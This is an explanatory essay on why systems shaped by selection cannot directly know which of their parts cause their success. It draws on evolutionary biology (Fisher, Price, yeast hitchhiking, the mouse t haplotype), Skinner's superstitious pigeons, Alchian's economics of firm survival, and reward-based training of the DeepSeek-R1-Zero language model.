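# Why a system selected by an external fitness function cannot directly know which of its own parts are successful

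## What selection reveals to a system and what it leaves hidden

A selection process is any procedure that keeps, copies or changes systems according to how well they score. Examples include natural selection, market competition between firms and the training of a neural network. The fitness function is the criterion by which the process scores a whole system. Variants are the different systems, or versions of one system, that the process compares. A part is anything that can differ between variants, such as a gene, a rule, a habit, a numerical weight in a neural network or a pattern of reasoning.

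Systems that survive selection often do something extremely well, but an argument found in biology, economics and computer science holds that they have no direct knowledge of which of their parts make them successful. The evidence about which parts helped comes from comparing many variants or trials, of which a single system is only one.

### An animal, a firm and a neural network

*Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober, 2010) describes a population in which only some animals have hearts. The hearts pump blood and also make thumping noises. Pumping blood helps the animals survive and reproduce, and some generations later every animal has a heart. A part's contribution is how much the system's score would change if the part were absent or different in a stated way. The noise has spread through the population along with pumping, even though pumping makes a large contribution and the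 noise makes none.

Nobody wrote down a fitness function for natural selection. *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* (Toffoli, 2000) illustrates this with the cheetah, which looks as though it had been designed for speed. Stealth or a different metabolism might have brought the same advantage, so people can only add the description "for speed" afterwards.

For a firm, the score is profit or loss. Levinthal, in *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* (2021), observes that markets reward organisations, not the ideas or business plans inside them. Employees receive only what the firm's accounting and incentive schemes pass on. Levinthal gives the example of the chip maker Intel, which at one time allocated factory capacity by products' profit margins and so moved production towards logic chips. But it allocated research money according to its view of itself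 as a memory company, and most of that money kept going to memory.

The neural network is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a number called the reward strengthens or weakens behaviour. For each question the training program draws 16 outputs from the network, each consisting of written-out reasoning and a final answer. Fixed rules check whether the answer is correct and whether the output has the right format, and the program adds the two results. The rules place no constraint on the content of the reasoning. The program then compares each output's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

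$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 have the right format. Each correct output then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. The program shifts the weights to make the correct outputs more probable and the wrong ones less probable. Within a correct output, an essential step and a pointless detour get the same advantage of about 1.7. If all 16 answers are correct, every output's reward equals the mean, and the program learns nothing from the group.

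The program's changes to the weights here are credit, meaning the changes that a selection process or learning rule actually makes to a part because of a score. Credit can differ from contribution, as it does for the detour. Intel credited its products in two inconsistent ways at once, through factory space and through research money. Demski (2019), in *The Credit Assignment Problem*, defines credit assignment as the problem of turning feedback into improvements to a strategy made of interacting pieces. The pieces can be rules, people or the weights of a network.

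### Three parts and one score

A small example shows how much a score leaves hidden. Suppose parts A, B and C can each be present or absent, and all eight variants are equally common. A variant's score is 10 + 4A − 2B + 0C, where each letter is 1 if the part is present and 0 if it is absent. Variants that score 11 or more survive.

| Parts present | Score | Survives |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | no |
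| A | 14 | yes |
| B | 8 | no |
| C | 10 | no |
| A, B | 12 | yes |
| A, C | 14 | yes |
| B, C | 8 | no |
| A, B, C | 12 | yes |

The variant with all three parts scores 12. Even if it is given that score, it cannot tell how much each part contributed. The score would be the same if B added 2 and the other parts did nothing, or if every variant scored 12 whatever its parts. There are four unknowns (the starting value and three effects) but only one equation.

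Selection raises A from 50% of the population to 100%. B and C stay at 50%, because two of the four survivors carry each of them. A survivor may therefore carry a part that helps it, a part that harms it and a part that does nothing, and its survival is not evidence that any particular one of them helped.

Anyone who has all eight scores can recover each part's effect exactly by comparing the average scores of variants with and without it. Variants with A average 13 and those without it average 9, so A's effect is 4. The averages are 10 and 12 for B, an effect of −2, and 11 and 11 for C, an effect of 0. Population geneticists do a related calculation with the Price equation, which ties the spread of a part to its covariance with reproductive success. After the cull, this comparison is no longer possible for A because every surviving variant has it. B's negative effect still shows among the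 survivors as the gap between 14 and 12, but a second round with a cutoff of 13 would remove that gap.

The averages are easy to interpret here because the effects add up. Suppose instead that A adds its 4 points only when C is present. Removing A from the full variant then lowers the score by 4, and so does removing C, but removing both also lowers it by 4, not 8. A adds nothing to a variant without C. The definition of contribution therefore requires a stated comparison, because A has no single contribution that holds across all variants.

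### Parts that travel together

The example also assumed that the parts occur independently. If they don't, a harmful part can spread. If half the population has both A and B and the other half has neither, the scores are 12 and 10, and selection with the same bar of 11 raises B's share from 50% to 100%, even though B lowers the score by 2 points. B is then a hitchhiker, a part that spreads because it occurs together with a useful one. Genes close together on a chromosome can hitchhike in this way, and a single gene with two effects can spread a neutral trait along with an advantageous one.

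Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. Selection *of* a trait occurs when its bearers have higher average fitness than those without it, while selection *for* a trait occurs when having it causes them to survive and reproduce better. Sober illustrates the difference with a toy that sorts marbles through round holes. If all the round marbles happen to be red, only red marbles fall through, but the toy selects for shape, not colour.

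Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini drew a much stronger conclusion in their book *What Darwin Got Wrong*. They argued that because natural selection is mindless, it cannot favour one of two traits that occur in exactly the same organisms, so claims that it did are untrue. If they were right, there would be no fact about the harm done by the travelling B, hidden or otherwise. Sober accepts that selection is mindless and that two perfectly correlated traits will spread together. But he replies that selection for a trait is a matter of causation, and experiments can separate causes that occur together in nature. An experimenter could muffle the noise of hearts while letting them pump. Given two perfectly correlated genes, a laboratory can knock out each one separately, then both, and see how survival changes. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini themselves allowed that one can find out whether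 the whisky or the ice in a drink makes people tipsy, and it is hard to see why hearts should be different. So there is a fact about which part helped, and the difficulty lies in finding it out.

### Four barriers

Four separate barriers stand between a system and that fact:

1. The score goes to the selection process and not to the system.
2. The score comes after the life or the run is over.
3. The score is one number for many parts.
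4. The score leaves open what would have happened with a different part.

They come apart in practice. A firm reads its own profit figures, so it escapes the first while the third remains in full force.

The score bypasses a system only if the system has no channel that carries the score or something close to it. Genetic algorithms, for example, are computer programs that imitate natural selection by evaluating strings of symbols, giving the better ones more offspring and replacing the old population with the new one. Toffoli notes that the part of the program that does the breeding need not have any information about what a string means, and the strings themselves receive no information. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, the reward enters the formula that changes the weights but is not part of the text that the network processes. An internal signal can give a system some information about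 its score. Hunger in an animal and a set of accounts in a firm are proxies, which the system can observe or pursue and which went along with a high score during selection. But a system can also perform well without any such signal. Demski, in *Selection vs Control* (2019), points out that a plant achieves complicated results with no target that anyone can find represented in it, and where a system does have an inner objective, it need not match the criterion that selected the system.

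Lateness matters when the score arrives after the last moment at which the system could use it. Evolution is the extreme case. An animal cannot learn within its lifetime from evolution's own feedback since, as Demski puts it, "it requires them to die". Even a count of offspring at death would come too early, because parenting and grandparenting affect how well later generations reproduce. What lifts the barrier is memory that outlasts the trial. A single output of DeepSeek-R1-Zero is finished before the rules score it, but the weights persist through 10,400 training steps, so the network that answers the next question is already a little different. (It holds the result of earlier scores, which is some way short of holding the reasons for them.)

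Firms usually judge projects early rather than wait for final results, but an early score helps only as far as it correlates with the final one. A promising project can look bad at first, and a hopeless one can look good. Levinthal describes a model, built with Hart Posen, that compares two ways of developing a new business: perfecting the technology first, or working on technology, manufacturing and marketing together. The first approach brings quick gains and survives early screening more often. Among the survivors, though, the joint approach performs better on average, because its early results are a better guide to its final ones.

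Having a single score for many parts would do little harm if the system had a good model of how the parts produce it. Demski gives the example of a firm, whose managers can break low profit down into weak sales and high production costs, trace poor sales to a fault in the product, and disregard a bad year that they can blame on the wider economy. General Electric went further under Reginald Jones, who regrouped its activities into smaller strategic business units because the existing divisions were too coarse for him to allocate capital intelligently. Levinthal warns that this kind of accounting treats the units as independent, when a diversified firm exists precisely because they are not. The model may be useful and still credit the wrong parts, much as separate figures for A and C would if A worked only together with C.

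A reward for a reasoning model's final answer would likewise credit all the text in an output equally, whether or not it helped. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied reflection, meaning everything a model writes after its first candidate answer. They collected 3,427 outputs from each of eight models on mathematics problems and used another language model to mark where candidate answers appeared. Over 90% of reflections did not change the answer. Reflection made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the text, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

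Reflection contributed little to the run in which it occurred, but somewhat more as training material. Kang and colleagues also trained two smaller models on worked solutions, cutting the solutions off after the first candidate answer in one training set and after the sixth in another, while keeping the total amount of text equal. The models trained on the longer solutions scored 4.05 points higher on average, and 3.75 of those points came from getting the first answer right more often.

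A system that acts once sees only the result of that action, not what an alternative would have brought. This is the hardest barrier to overcome from inside. Demski contrasts it with prediction, where the event itself shows what the right output would have been. A firm that earned $100,000 this quarter cannot tell from that figure whether its chief executive deserves a bonus. The barrier holds only if the system is confined to a single path. A system can overcome it with access to other variants, or with a model of the environment good enough to work out what another action would have brought.

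How much turns on the choice of alternative is clear from work on the word "wait". DeepSeek-AI reported that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in training, and that at one point the model abruptly began to write "wait" much more often while reconsidering its work. They called this an "aha moment". But a habit that becomes common in a successful network could be an A, a B or a C. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, trained small open models in a similar way and used a language model to label outputs in which the reasoning changed course midway. For the smallest model they report:

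- Over all tasks together, outputs with a change of course were correct 2.6% of the time, against 16.4% for the others.
- In mathematics alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%. Comparing outputs to the same problem shrinks this gap to about 8 points.
- In crossword clues, outputs with a change of course did better, at 20.1% against 9.6%, though this advantage is no longer statistically clear once the problem is held fixed.
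- When the researchers ran the model again with an added instruction to reconsider, accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%.

None of these comparisons can be made from a single output, and the pooled figure is the least informative of them. Changes of course were most frequent in a sliding-block puzzle that the model almost never solved, which lowers their average success rate whatever their effect. The comparison within problems is better, but a run that is already going wrong may be more likely to change course, so it doesn't show that the change causes the failure. The added instruction is a real intervention, and in mathematics it turned about twice as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong, though some of its effect may come from the second pass rather than the wording. The detector also depends on explicit phrases such as "wait", and the trained models were small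 ones from 2024, so the figures may not hold for larger or newer systems.

### Who is in a position to compare

Writers on this subject often say that only an external observer can see which parts succeed. This observer can be anyone or anything placed to compare variants, and it need not be a mind. The marble toy separates round from square without any knowledge of geometry, and DeepSeek's training program compares 16 rewards with a few lines of arithmetic. Even an external observer may be unable to tell which parts succeed. If A and B always occur together in a population, an observer has both scores, 12 and 10, but cannot tell how much of the difference comes from each part without separating them.

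The word "external" is also slightly misleading, because a system can sometimes take an external position towards itself. The argument rules out only direct knowledge, which would mean reading a part's contribution from the system's own state as it runs, without comparison or inference. The system can still learn indirectly which parts are successful, through a proxy, a model, remembered trials or a view of other variants.

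Firms often acquire indirect knowledge. A manufacturer with several plants can introduce a new process in one and compare it with the old process in the others, at a fraction of the cost of converting them all. Aircraft designers test a prototype in a wind tunnel or a simulation before anyone flies it. A firm can also study its competitors, which together have tried far more alternatives than it could afford to try itself. Levinthal counts this as real evidence with an obvious weakness, since another firm's plant differs from one's own in many ways besides the process.

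## How biologists measure the success of a part, from 1918

Biologists study selected systems from the outside, with advantages that a firm studying its competitors lacks. They can compare thousands of organisms, count the offspring and, in a laboratory, decide which genes an organism carries. Their methods go back to a 1918 paper by the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher, who explained the resemblance between relatives by adding up the small effects of many genes. This requires one number per gene, but the same gene can have different effects in different organisms, so it is not obvious what that number should be.

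### Fisher's average effect

Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. The two copies may be different versions, called alleles. Suppose animals with no copy of a certain allele score 10, those with one copy score 13 and those with two score 14. Replacing another allele with this one adds 3 points if the animal had no copy of it, but only 1 point if the animal already had one.

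Fisher's solution was the average effect of a gene substitution. As *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* explains, he defined it as a linear regression: plot each individual's score against its number of copies (0, 1 or 2), fit the best straight line, and take the slope. In the example, if animals mate at random and the allele makes up a share $p$ of all copies in the population, the slope is

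$$\text{average effect} = 3(1-p) + 1p$$

The allele's chemistry stays the same, but its average effect falls from 2.8 when it is rare (10%) to 1.2 when it is common (90%), because most new copies then end up in animals that already have one.

Geneticists call this kind of interaction dominance when it is between the two copies of one gene, and epistasis when it is between different genes. A researcher could avoid the averaging by fixing all the other genes and measuring the effect of a single substitution against that background. But *Uncovering the Genetic Architectures of Quantitative Traits* points out that nobody can do this for every background. The human genome has roughly 10 million sites at which two variants are both reasonably common, and each site can be in three states, which gives three to the power of ten million combinations. The practical alternative is to average over the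 combinations that actually exist, so the result depends on which ones exist.

### Price's equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that connects the spread of a part to the scores of the organisms that carry it. If offspring inherit the part exactly as their parents had it, the equation is

$$\Delta p = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W, x)}{\bar{W}}$$

- $x$ is 1 for an organism that has the part and 0 for one that lacks it.
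- $p$ is the share of the population that has the part, and $\Delta p$ is the change in that share over one generation.
- $W$ is an organism's score, here its number of offspring, and $\bar{W}$ is the mean score of the population.
- $\mathrm{Cov}(W, x)$ is the covariance, the average of $(W - \bar{W})(x - p)$ over all organisms. It is positive if organisms with the part tend to score above the mean.

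*Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* gives the full equation, which adds a second term for transmission bias, the systematic differences between parents and their offspring.

The eight variants of the three-part example have a mean score of 11. Variants with A average 13, 2 above the mean, and those without it average 9, 2 below. Since $x - p$ is 0.5 for the first group and −0.5 for the second, the covariance is 1. If the variants reproduce in proportion to their scores, with no cutoff, A's share grows by 1/11.

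| Part | Average effect | Covariance with score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 50% | 59.1% |
| B | −2 | −0.5 | 50% | 45.5% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Fisher's average effects also give the improvement in the population. Multiplying each effect by the change in the part's share and adding the results gives (4 × 0.091) + (−2 × −0.045), or about 0.45, which raises the mean score from 11 to about 11.45. Fisher called the general result the fundamental theorem of natural selection. The theorem holds the average effects constant while the shares change. According to *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, this reflects Fisher's view that selection directly changes how common the genes are, while a change of context changes their average effects.

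We cannot calculate any of these numbers from a single organism. The variant with all three parts scores 12, but the covariance for A also depends on the mean of 11 and on the scores of variants that lack A. In a population of one, the organism's score is the mean, so the covariance is zero for every part, including the parts that keep it alive. A's covariance also falls to zero once every organism has A. Organisms with A leave more offspring without any calculation of the covariance, and the equation describes the result.

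Sober made a related argument in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), that natural selection cannot explain why an individual organism has the traits it has rather than different ones. Philosophers have disputed this. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, defends Sober's position against Bence Nanay, arguing that Nanay's criticism does not address it. The point about measurement does not depend on this dispute, because the covariance is a property of the population whatever selection explains about its members.

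A part's covariance with fitness also depends on how common other genes are. Suppose no organism has B, half have A, and A occurs independently of C. A adds its 4 points only in organisms that also have C. If 10% of organisms have C, A's average effect is 0.4 points and its share grows by 1 percentage point in a generation. If 90% have C, the average effect is 3.6 points and A's share grows by 7.6 percentage points. In both populations, an organism with both A and C gets the same 4 points from A.

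Experiments suggest that this sort of dependence is normal. *Environment-independent distribution of mutational effects emerges from microscopic epistasis* reports how 94 mutations affected growth in a range of strains and environments. Of these, 88 were beneficial in at least one strain, but no mutation was beneficial everywhere or harmful everywhere. In *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, researchers tested five mutations that had spread early in a long-running experiment with the bacterium *E. coli* and that biologists had considered beneficial under all conditions. They put the mutations into the ancestral strain, singly and in pairs, and marked the mutants with red or yellow fluorescent proteins to count them. The benefit of a mutation depended on how common the mutant was in its population.

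### When a useless part spreads

So far C has stayed at 50%, as a part that does nothing should. Now suppose that C occurs only together with A. Half the population has both parts, the other half has neither, and B is absent. The two halves score 14 and 10, so the mean is 12. Both parts have a covariance of 1 with the score, so both rise from 50% to 58.3%, and C gets as much credit as A although it contributes nothing.

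Fisher called the credit a gene receives its average excess, which *The Price Equation Program* defines as the gene's relative growth over one generation. Here it is 16.7% for both A and C. His average effect comes closer to contribution, because a regression can include several parts at once and so compare organisms that differ in C but are alike in A. *Predicting the purebred-crossbred genetic correlation from the genetic variance components* notes that the average excess and average effect of a single gene are the same under random mating. They differ when parts tend to be inherited together.

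The regression can separate the effects of two parts only if some organisms have one part without the other. Suppose 40% of the population has both A and C, 40% has neither, 10% has only A and 10% has only C. Organisms with C average 13.2 and those without it average 10.8, so C's share still grows, from 50% to 55%. But organisms with A score 14 whether or not they have C, and those without A score 10 whether or not they have C. The regression therefore gives A an effect of 4 and C an effect of 0. Without the two groups of 10%, the regression has no unique solution, because any division of the 4 points between A and C fits the data equally well.

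Sexual reproduction keeps producing such mixed organisms by shuffling the parents' genes. In a population that reproduces only by division, a new mutation stays with whatever other mutations its cell already has, so a useless one can spread to the whole population if the others are beneficial.

### Separating the mutations of yeast

Lang, Rice and colleagues (2013), in *Pervasive Genetic Hitchhiking and Clonal Interference in 40 Evolving Yeast Populations*, followed yeast that reproduced asexually for 1,000 generations. Mutations spread in groups, or cohorts, that became common at the same time. The sequencing data showed which cohorts had succeeded, but not which of their mutations had caused that success.

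To find out, Buskirk, Peace and Lang (2017), in *Hitchhiking and epistasis give rise to cohort dynamics in adapting populations*, took 116 mutations from 11 of the evolved lineages and broke up the combinations:

1. They crossed evolved yeast with its ancestor, which yielded thousands of spores, each with a random selection of the evolved mutations.
2. They let the resulting mixture grow and compete.
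3. They sequenced the mixture's DNA repeatedly and tracked how common each mutation became.

After the cross, C no longer always accompanies A. Much as in the eight variants, each part occurs with and without the others. In *Large-scale study of adaptation in yeast* (2017), Gregory Lang explains that the researchers then told the mutations apart by whether they became more common. A driver, which speeds up growth, does so at a rate proportional to its effect, while a hitchhiker does not.

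About 20% of the mutations were drivers, with a typical benefit of 3.3%. Nearly 80% had no discernible effect, and less than 1% were harmful. So about four in five of the mutations that succeeded in these populations did not owe their success to their own effects. A third of the 31 cohorts contained no identifiable driver, and Buskirk and colleagues found that hitchhiking alone could explain how those cohorts rose.

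One pair of mutations, in the genes *HSL7* and *KEL1*, had little effect separately but a substantial benefit together. Either one therefore counts as a driver if the researcher tests it by removing it from the pair, but as a hitchhiker if the researcher adds it alone to the ancestor.

A mutation with "no discernible effect" may still have a small one. In *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* (2024), Plavskin, de Biase and colleagues studied yeast whose ancestors had accumulated mutations largely shielded from selection. They filmed colonies under a microscope to measure growth in 70 strains, then used a statistical model to infer the mutations' effects. Most effects were tiny and nearly all were negative. Mutations in short repeated stretches of DNA changed growth by about 0.3% on average, which is too little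 for many methods to detect. The researchers conclude that harmful hitchhikers may be a significant burden on evolving lineages. If so, some of Buskirk's apparently neutral mutations, which the study did not include, are more like B than like C.

Researchers can also leave the combinations intact and look for genes that mutate in many separate populations, since those genes probably matter. *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* describes extensive repetition among genes and pathways, though the exact mutations are usually unpredictable. This method takes less work than crossing, but Lang found that it had missed rare mutations and those with weak effects.

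Repetition can also make a mutation look useful when it doesn't improve growth. In the long-running *E. coli* experiment, half of the populations evolved an unusually high mutation rate. A mutation that damages DNA repair raises this rate, and it can spread by hitchhiking on the useful mutations it makes more likely. *Molecular Clock of Neutral Mutations in a Fitness-Increasing Evolutionary Process* examined one such mutation in a different *E. coli* population, where it had spread together with four others. The researchers built ten genomes, five by adding one of these mutations to the earlier genome and five by reversing one in the later genome. The growth rates indicated that the repair mutation had hitchhiked on at least one of the other four. A mutation of this type could therefore recur in many populations by hitchhiking each time.

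More recent experiments follow far more variants. In *Experimental evolution of yeast reveals trade-offs between early and late stationary phase*, researchers tagged about 500,000 yeast lineages with DNA barcodes and tracked how common each became, under regimes that differed in how long the yeast went without growing between feedings. The barcodes show which lineages are succeeding, but tracking lineages, however precisely, doesn't by itself show how much each mutation contributes. To look for the responsible mutations, the researchers had to isolate promising cells, and they sequenced the genomes of 480 of them.

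Cancer researchers have the same problem with tumours, where a few driver mutations cause the growth and many others, called hitchhikers, are inherited along with them. A treatment aimed at a hitchhiker would be useless. Identifying the drivers is harder than in yeast because the human genome is far larger and nobody can cross a patient's tumour with its ancestor.

### Genes that spread at the organism's expense

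Unlike hitchhikers, which spread because of a useful neighbour, segregation distorters are genes that spread by getting into more than their fair share of an organism's eggs or sperm. They can spread even if they harm the organism that carries them.

The best-known example is the *t* haplotype of the house mouse, a set of linked genes that takes up about a third of chromosome 17. A male with one *t* chromosome and one normal chromosome makes equal numbers of both kinds of sperm. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* explains that the *t* genes produce a poison that impairs the sperm's tails and an antidote that protects only the sperm carrying *t*. Such a male can pass *t* to as many as 99% of his offspring, while females pass it on at the normal rate of 50%. The genes for the poison and the antidote have to stay together, because a chromosome with the poison alone would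 disable all the sperm. Four inverted stretches of DNA keep them together by preventing the usual shuffling of genes.

Most versions of *t* also carry a mutation that kills any embryo with two copies. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* found that the average litter falls from seven pups to four when both parents carry *t*.

A rough calculation shows how *t* can still spread. According to *Two isoforms of the RAC-specific guanine nucleotide exchange factor TIAM2 act oppositely*, about 10% of wild mice carry it. If each carrier has one copy, *t* makes up 5% of all copies of the chromosome. With random mating and 99% transmission by males, 5% of eggs carry *t* but 9.9% of sperm do. After the embryos with two copies die, *t* makes up about 7% of the copies in the next generation. In Price's equation this gain falls under transmission, because a male carrier's offspring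 inherit *t* far more often than his other copy of the chromosome, even if he has no more offspring than other males.

The calculation ignores any other disadvantages, and in reality *t* remains rare. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* links the decline of *t* in one wild population to females mating with several males.

Other mutations also hitchhike with the distorter. Kelemen and Vicoso (2017), in *Complex History and Differentiation Patterns of the t-Haplotype, a Mouse Meiotic Driver*, found that the *t* chromosome has accumulated more protein-changing mutations than the normal one, as geneticists expect where shuffling is rare. The excess was smaller in regions that had recently exchanged DNA with normal chromosomes. The *t* chromosome is successful if measured by its number of copies, but that is not evidence that it helps the mouse.

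### What selection can distinguish

In *The Nature of Selection*, Sober distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. By this distinction, there was selection for the driver mutations in yeast but not for the hitchhikers. There is also no selection for the *t* haplotype, because it increases its own transmission and not the mouse's reproduction.

The sorting toy in that book contains balls of three sizes, each size a different colour, and a stack of disks whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. When a child shakes it, the small green balls fall to the bottom and the large red ones stay at the top.

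Sober reconstructs the argument against the distinction in Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's *What Darwin Got Wrong*. It concerns two traits, T and T*, that occur in exactly the same organisms:

1. If there is selection for T but not for T*, certain claims about what would have happened must be true, such as that T would have spread without T* if the two had been separate.
2. Such claims can be true only if natural selection has intentions, like a breeder, or if there are laws about which traits it selects for.
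3. Natural selection has no intentions.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends too heavily on the circumstances.
5. So there is never selection for T but not for T*.

Sober accepts the first and third steps. He replies to the fourth that dependence on circumstances does not rule out laws. The gravitational force on the Earth depends on the mass of every other body, but there is still a law of gravity.

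He also gives an example from Fisher, about parents who produce either all sons or all daughters. If males outnumber females, selection favours producing daughters. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the average member of the rarer sex has more offspring, and parents of daughters get more grandchildren. This generalisation supports claims about what would happen in other populations, which is all the argument requires of a law. In this example, the mix of males and females in a population creates the selection within it, whereas the balls in the toy never change the size of the holes.

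The second step is weak too. Most people would accept that slipping on a banana skin caused a woman's fall without first identifying a law about banana skins. Ned Block and Philip Kitcher, in their 2010 review of the book for the *Boston Review*, argued that causation is enough to separate a useful trait from one that accompanies it. If dark colour helps moths to survive and reproduce, then dark colour makes the difference, and nothing further has to pick it out. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini had demanded a mechanism that connects a trait's effect on reproductive success to selection for that trait. Sober replies that by his definition these are the same fact, so no mechanism is needed to connect them.

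Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also responded to the example of the toy, saying that what a sieve sorts for depends on what its user wants. A cook sifting flour wants the smallest particles, and a prospector panning for gold wants the largest. Sober agrees that the user can call either end of the toy the winning one. But on either description, the toy sorts by size and not by colour, whatever the user wants.

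Sober has the stronger argument. The yeast experiments make sense only if there is a fact about which mutations in a cohort speed up growth. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini conceded that there is a fact about which of two correlated traits causes reproductive success, so their denial of selection for a trait comes down to a dispute about a definition. Fodor later told Sober that the book did not deny that selection can be for one of two such traits, and that its main thesis was that there can be no theory of selection for traits. Fisher's example counts against that thesis, which is about how general biology can be.

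Two traits that always occur together also spread together, so a complete record of how common each one was in every generation would be the same whichever of them caused the spread. To find out which one did, biologists have to find or make organisms that have one trait without the other, or understand the causes well enough to predict what such organisms would do. In a living population, they can do this with a cross or by knocking out a gene. For the ancestors in which hearts first spread, they have to experiment on living descendants, whose genes and surroundings have changed since then. The tests of 94 mutations in different strains and environments show how much such changes can matter.

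## Firms, habits and crafts that succeed for reasons their members do not know, from 1948

A yeast cell gets no signal when one of its mutations helps it grow, whereas a pigeon that finds food gets one immediately. But the food follows everything the bird has just been doing, and the bird does not see what would have happened if it had done something else.

### Pigeons fed by a clock

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner described eight pigeons that he kept at 75% of their well-fed weight and put in a cage for a few minutes each day. A clock brought a food hopper within reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight developed rituals so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly on the count. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting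 its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar.

Skinner argued that a bird tends to repeat whatever it happens to be doing when the food appears. It is then more likely to be doing the same thing when the next food arrives, which strengthens the habit further. If the bird was turning, the turning gets credit for the food, although the food would have come anyway.

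Such habits could last. Skinner fed one bird once a minute, and after he stopped the food it hopped from side to side more than 10,000 times before it mostly stopped. The hop came back when he resumed the feeding. When he stopped and resumed the feeding again, the bird took to walking about the cage instead.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure but recorded what the birds did in each second between feedings. Four pigeons received food regardless of their behaviour, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals that averaged 8 seconds. Soon after eating, the birds turned in circles, flapped their wings or did other things, depending on the bird. Later in the interval, each bird settled into one activity and kept it up until the food came. In all four birds, this activity eventually became pecking at the wall that held the feeder.

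Skinner's explanation does not easily account for how the pecking began. In the early sessions, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the feeder opening, so food most often followed this act. By his explanation it should have grown stronger, but it disappeared abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird did not peck at all in its first seven sessions, then switched to pecking in the eighth. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that predictable food brings out behaviour that the species already has, and that reinforcement then eliminates some of it, much as natural selection works on variants that it did not produce.

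Timberlake and Lucas (1985) compared these two explanations and arrived at a third, that the rituals come from the species' ways of searching for food. When the hopper was in the floor of a large chamber, the birds circled as if foraging on the ground. Skinner stood by his observation. In *Upon Further Reflection*, as the B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes it, he said he had repeated it many times and that the form of the ritual was unpredictable.

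So the pigeons are weaker evidence than they first appear for the idea that a learner credits whatever it did just before a reward, though they do suggest that a learner with a prompt signal can keep up an act that does nothing for it. Staddon and Simmelhag also tested four birds that had to peck a key to get their food, and these behaved much like the birds that were fed whatever they did. An observer who saw only the pecking could not tell whether it was needed to get the food. Staddon and Simmelhag describe a 1969 experiment by Williams and Williams in which pigeons had come to peck a key that lit up before food arrived. The birds kept pecking even when each peck turned off the light and cancelled the food, so the habit survived although it reduced the food they got.

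### Alchian's travellers

Economists had their own reasons to doubt that success requires understanding. Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that most economic models assume firms maximise profit with full knowledge of their technology and of prices. Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that "maximise profit" is not a usable instruction when the future is uncertain, because each action has a range of possible outcomes. If one action has a higher average profit and another has a narrower spread, the instruction does not settle which to choose.

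Alchian proposed that economists study how markets select firms. Firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their reasoning. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, with petrol stations on only one road. Someone who knows which road has petrol can predict where the traffic will be, even though the travellers chose blindly. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic moves too, although nobody has changed route, because only the travellers already on that road can keep going.

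The same reasoning applies to a rise in wages. Suppose two firms each have sales of 1,450. One relies on workers and the other on machines:

| | Workers | Cost of machines | Profit at a wage of 70 | Profit at a wage of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 10 | 500 | 250 | −50 |
| Firm 2 | 6 | 800 | 230 | 50 |

After the wage rise, Firm 1 goes out of business and the average surviving firm uses fewer workers. Both managers may have truthfully told an interviewer that wages don't affect how many people they hire. The manager of Firm 2 may credit good advertising for its survival. An economist who knows the costs can predict which kind of firm will last and explain afterwards which attribute mattered.

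The economist's advantage comes from knowing the conditions of survival, which the Chicago example simply grants. Looking at survivors is a poor substitute. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss has lost the lead. The chance that a pair is still playing after $n$ tosses is roughly

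$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

which falls so slowly that about a hundred pairs remain after ten years and around a dozen after a thousand, if the players' heirs carry on. A firm that has lasted a century may therefore have been lucky. Alchian says that nobody can rule this out without knowing how many firms started and how large and frequent their risks were.

Alchian did not think that managers act at random. He thought that they mostly imitate, copying whatever successful firms have in common, such as a conventional markup or a customary advertising budget. This is a good way to pick up hitchhikers, since a practice that all the successful firms share may be just as common among the failures. (Imitation can also help by accident, when a firm copies badly and the mistake turns out to be an improvement.)

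Managers can also use trial and error, but Alchian gives two conditions for it to lead to the best practice. They must be able to compare a trial's result with what other actions would have brought, and each improvement must lead to the next without a setback. If the second condition fails, they can get stuck, like a short-sighted grasshopper that climbs to the top of one rock in a heap but is still far from the top of the heap. If the market changes between trials, they cannot make the comparison that the first condition requires.

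Edith Penrose objected to Alchian's analogy with biology in 1952, arguing that people run firms deliberately and that a firm can try to change its environment as well as adapt to it. Alchian had allowed for deliberate behaviour, so her second point is the stronger objection. A company that lobbies for a subsidy is trying to change the conditions for its own survival, and an economist who treats those conditions as fixed will predict the wrong survivors.

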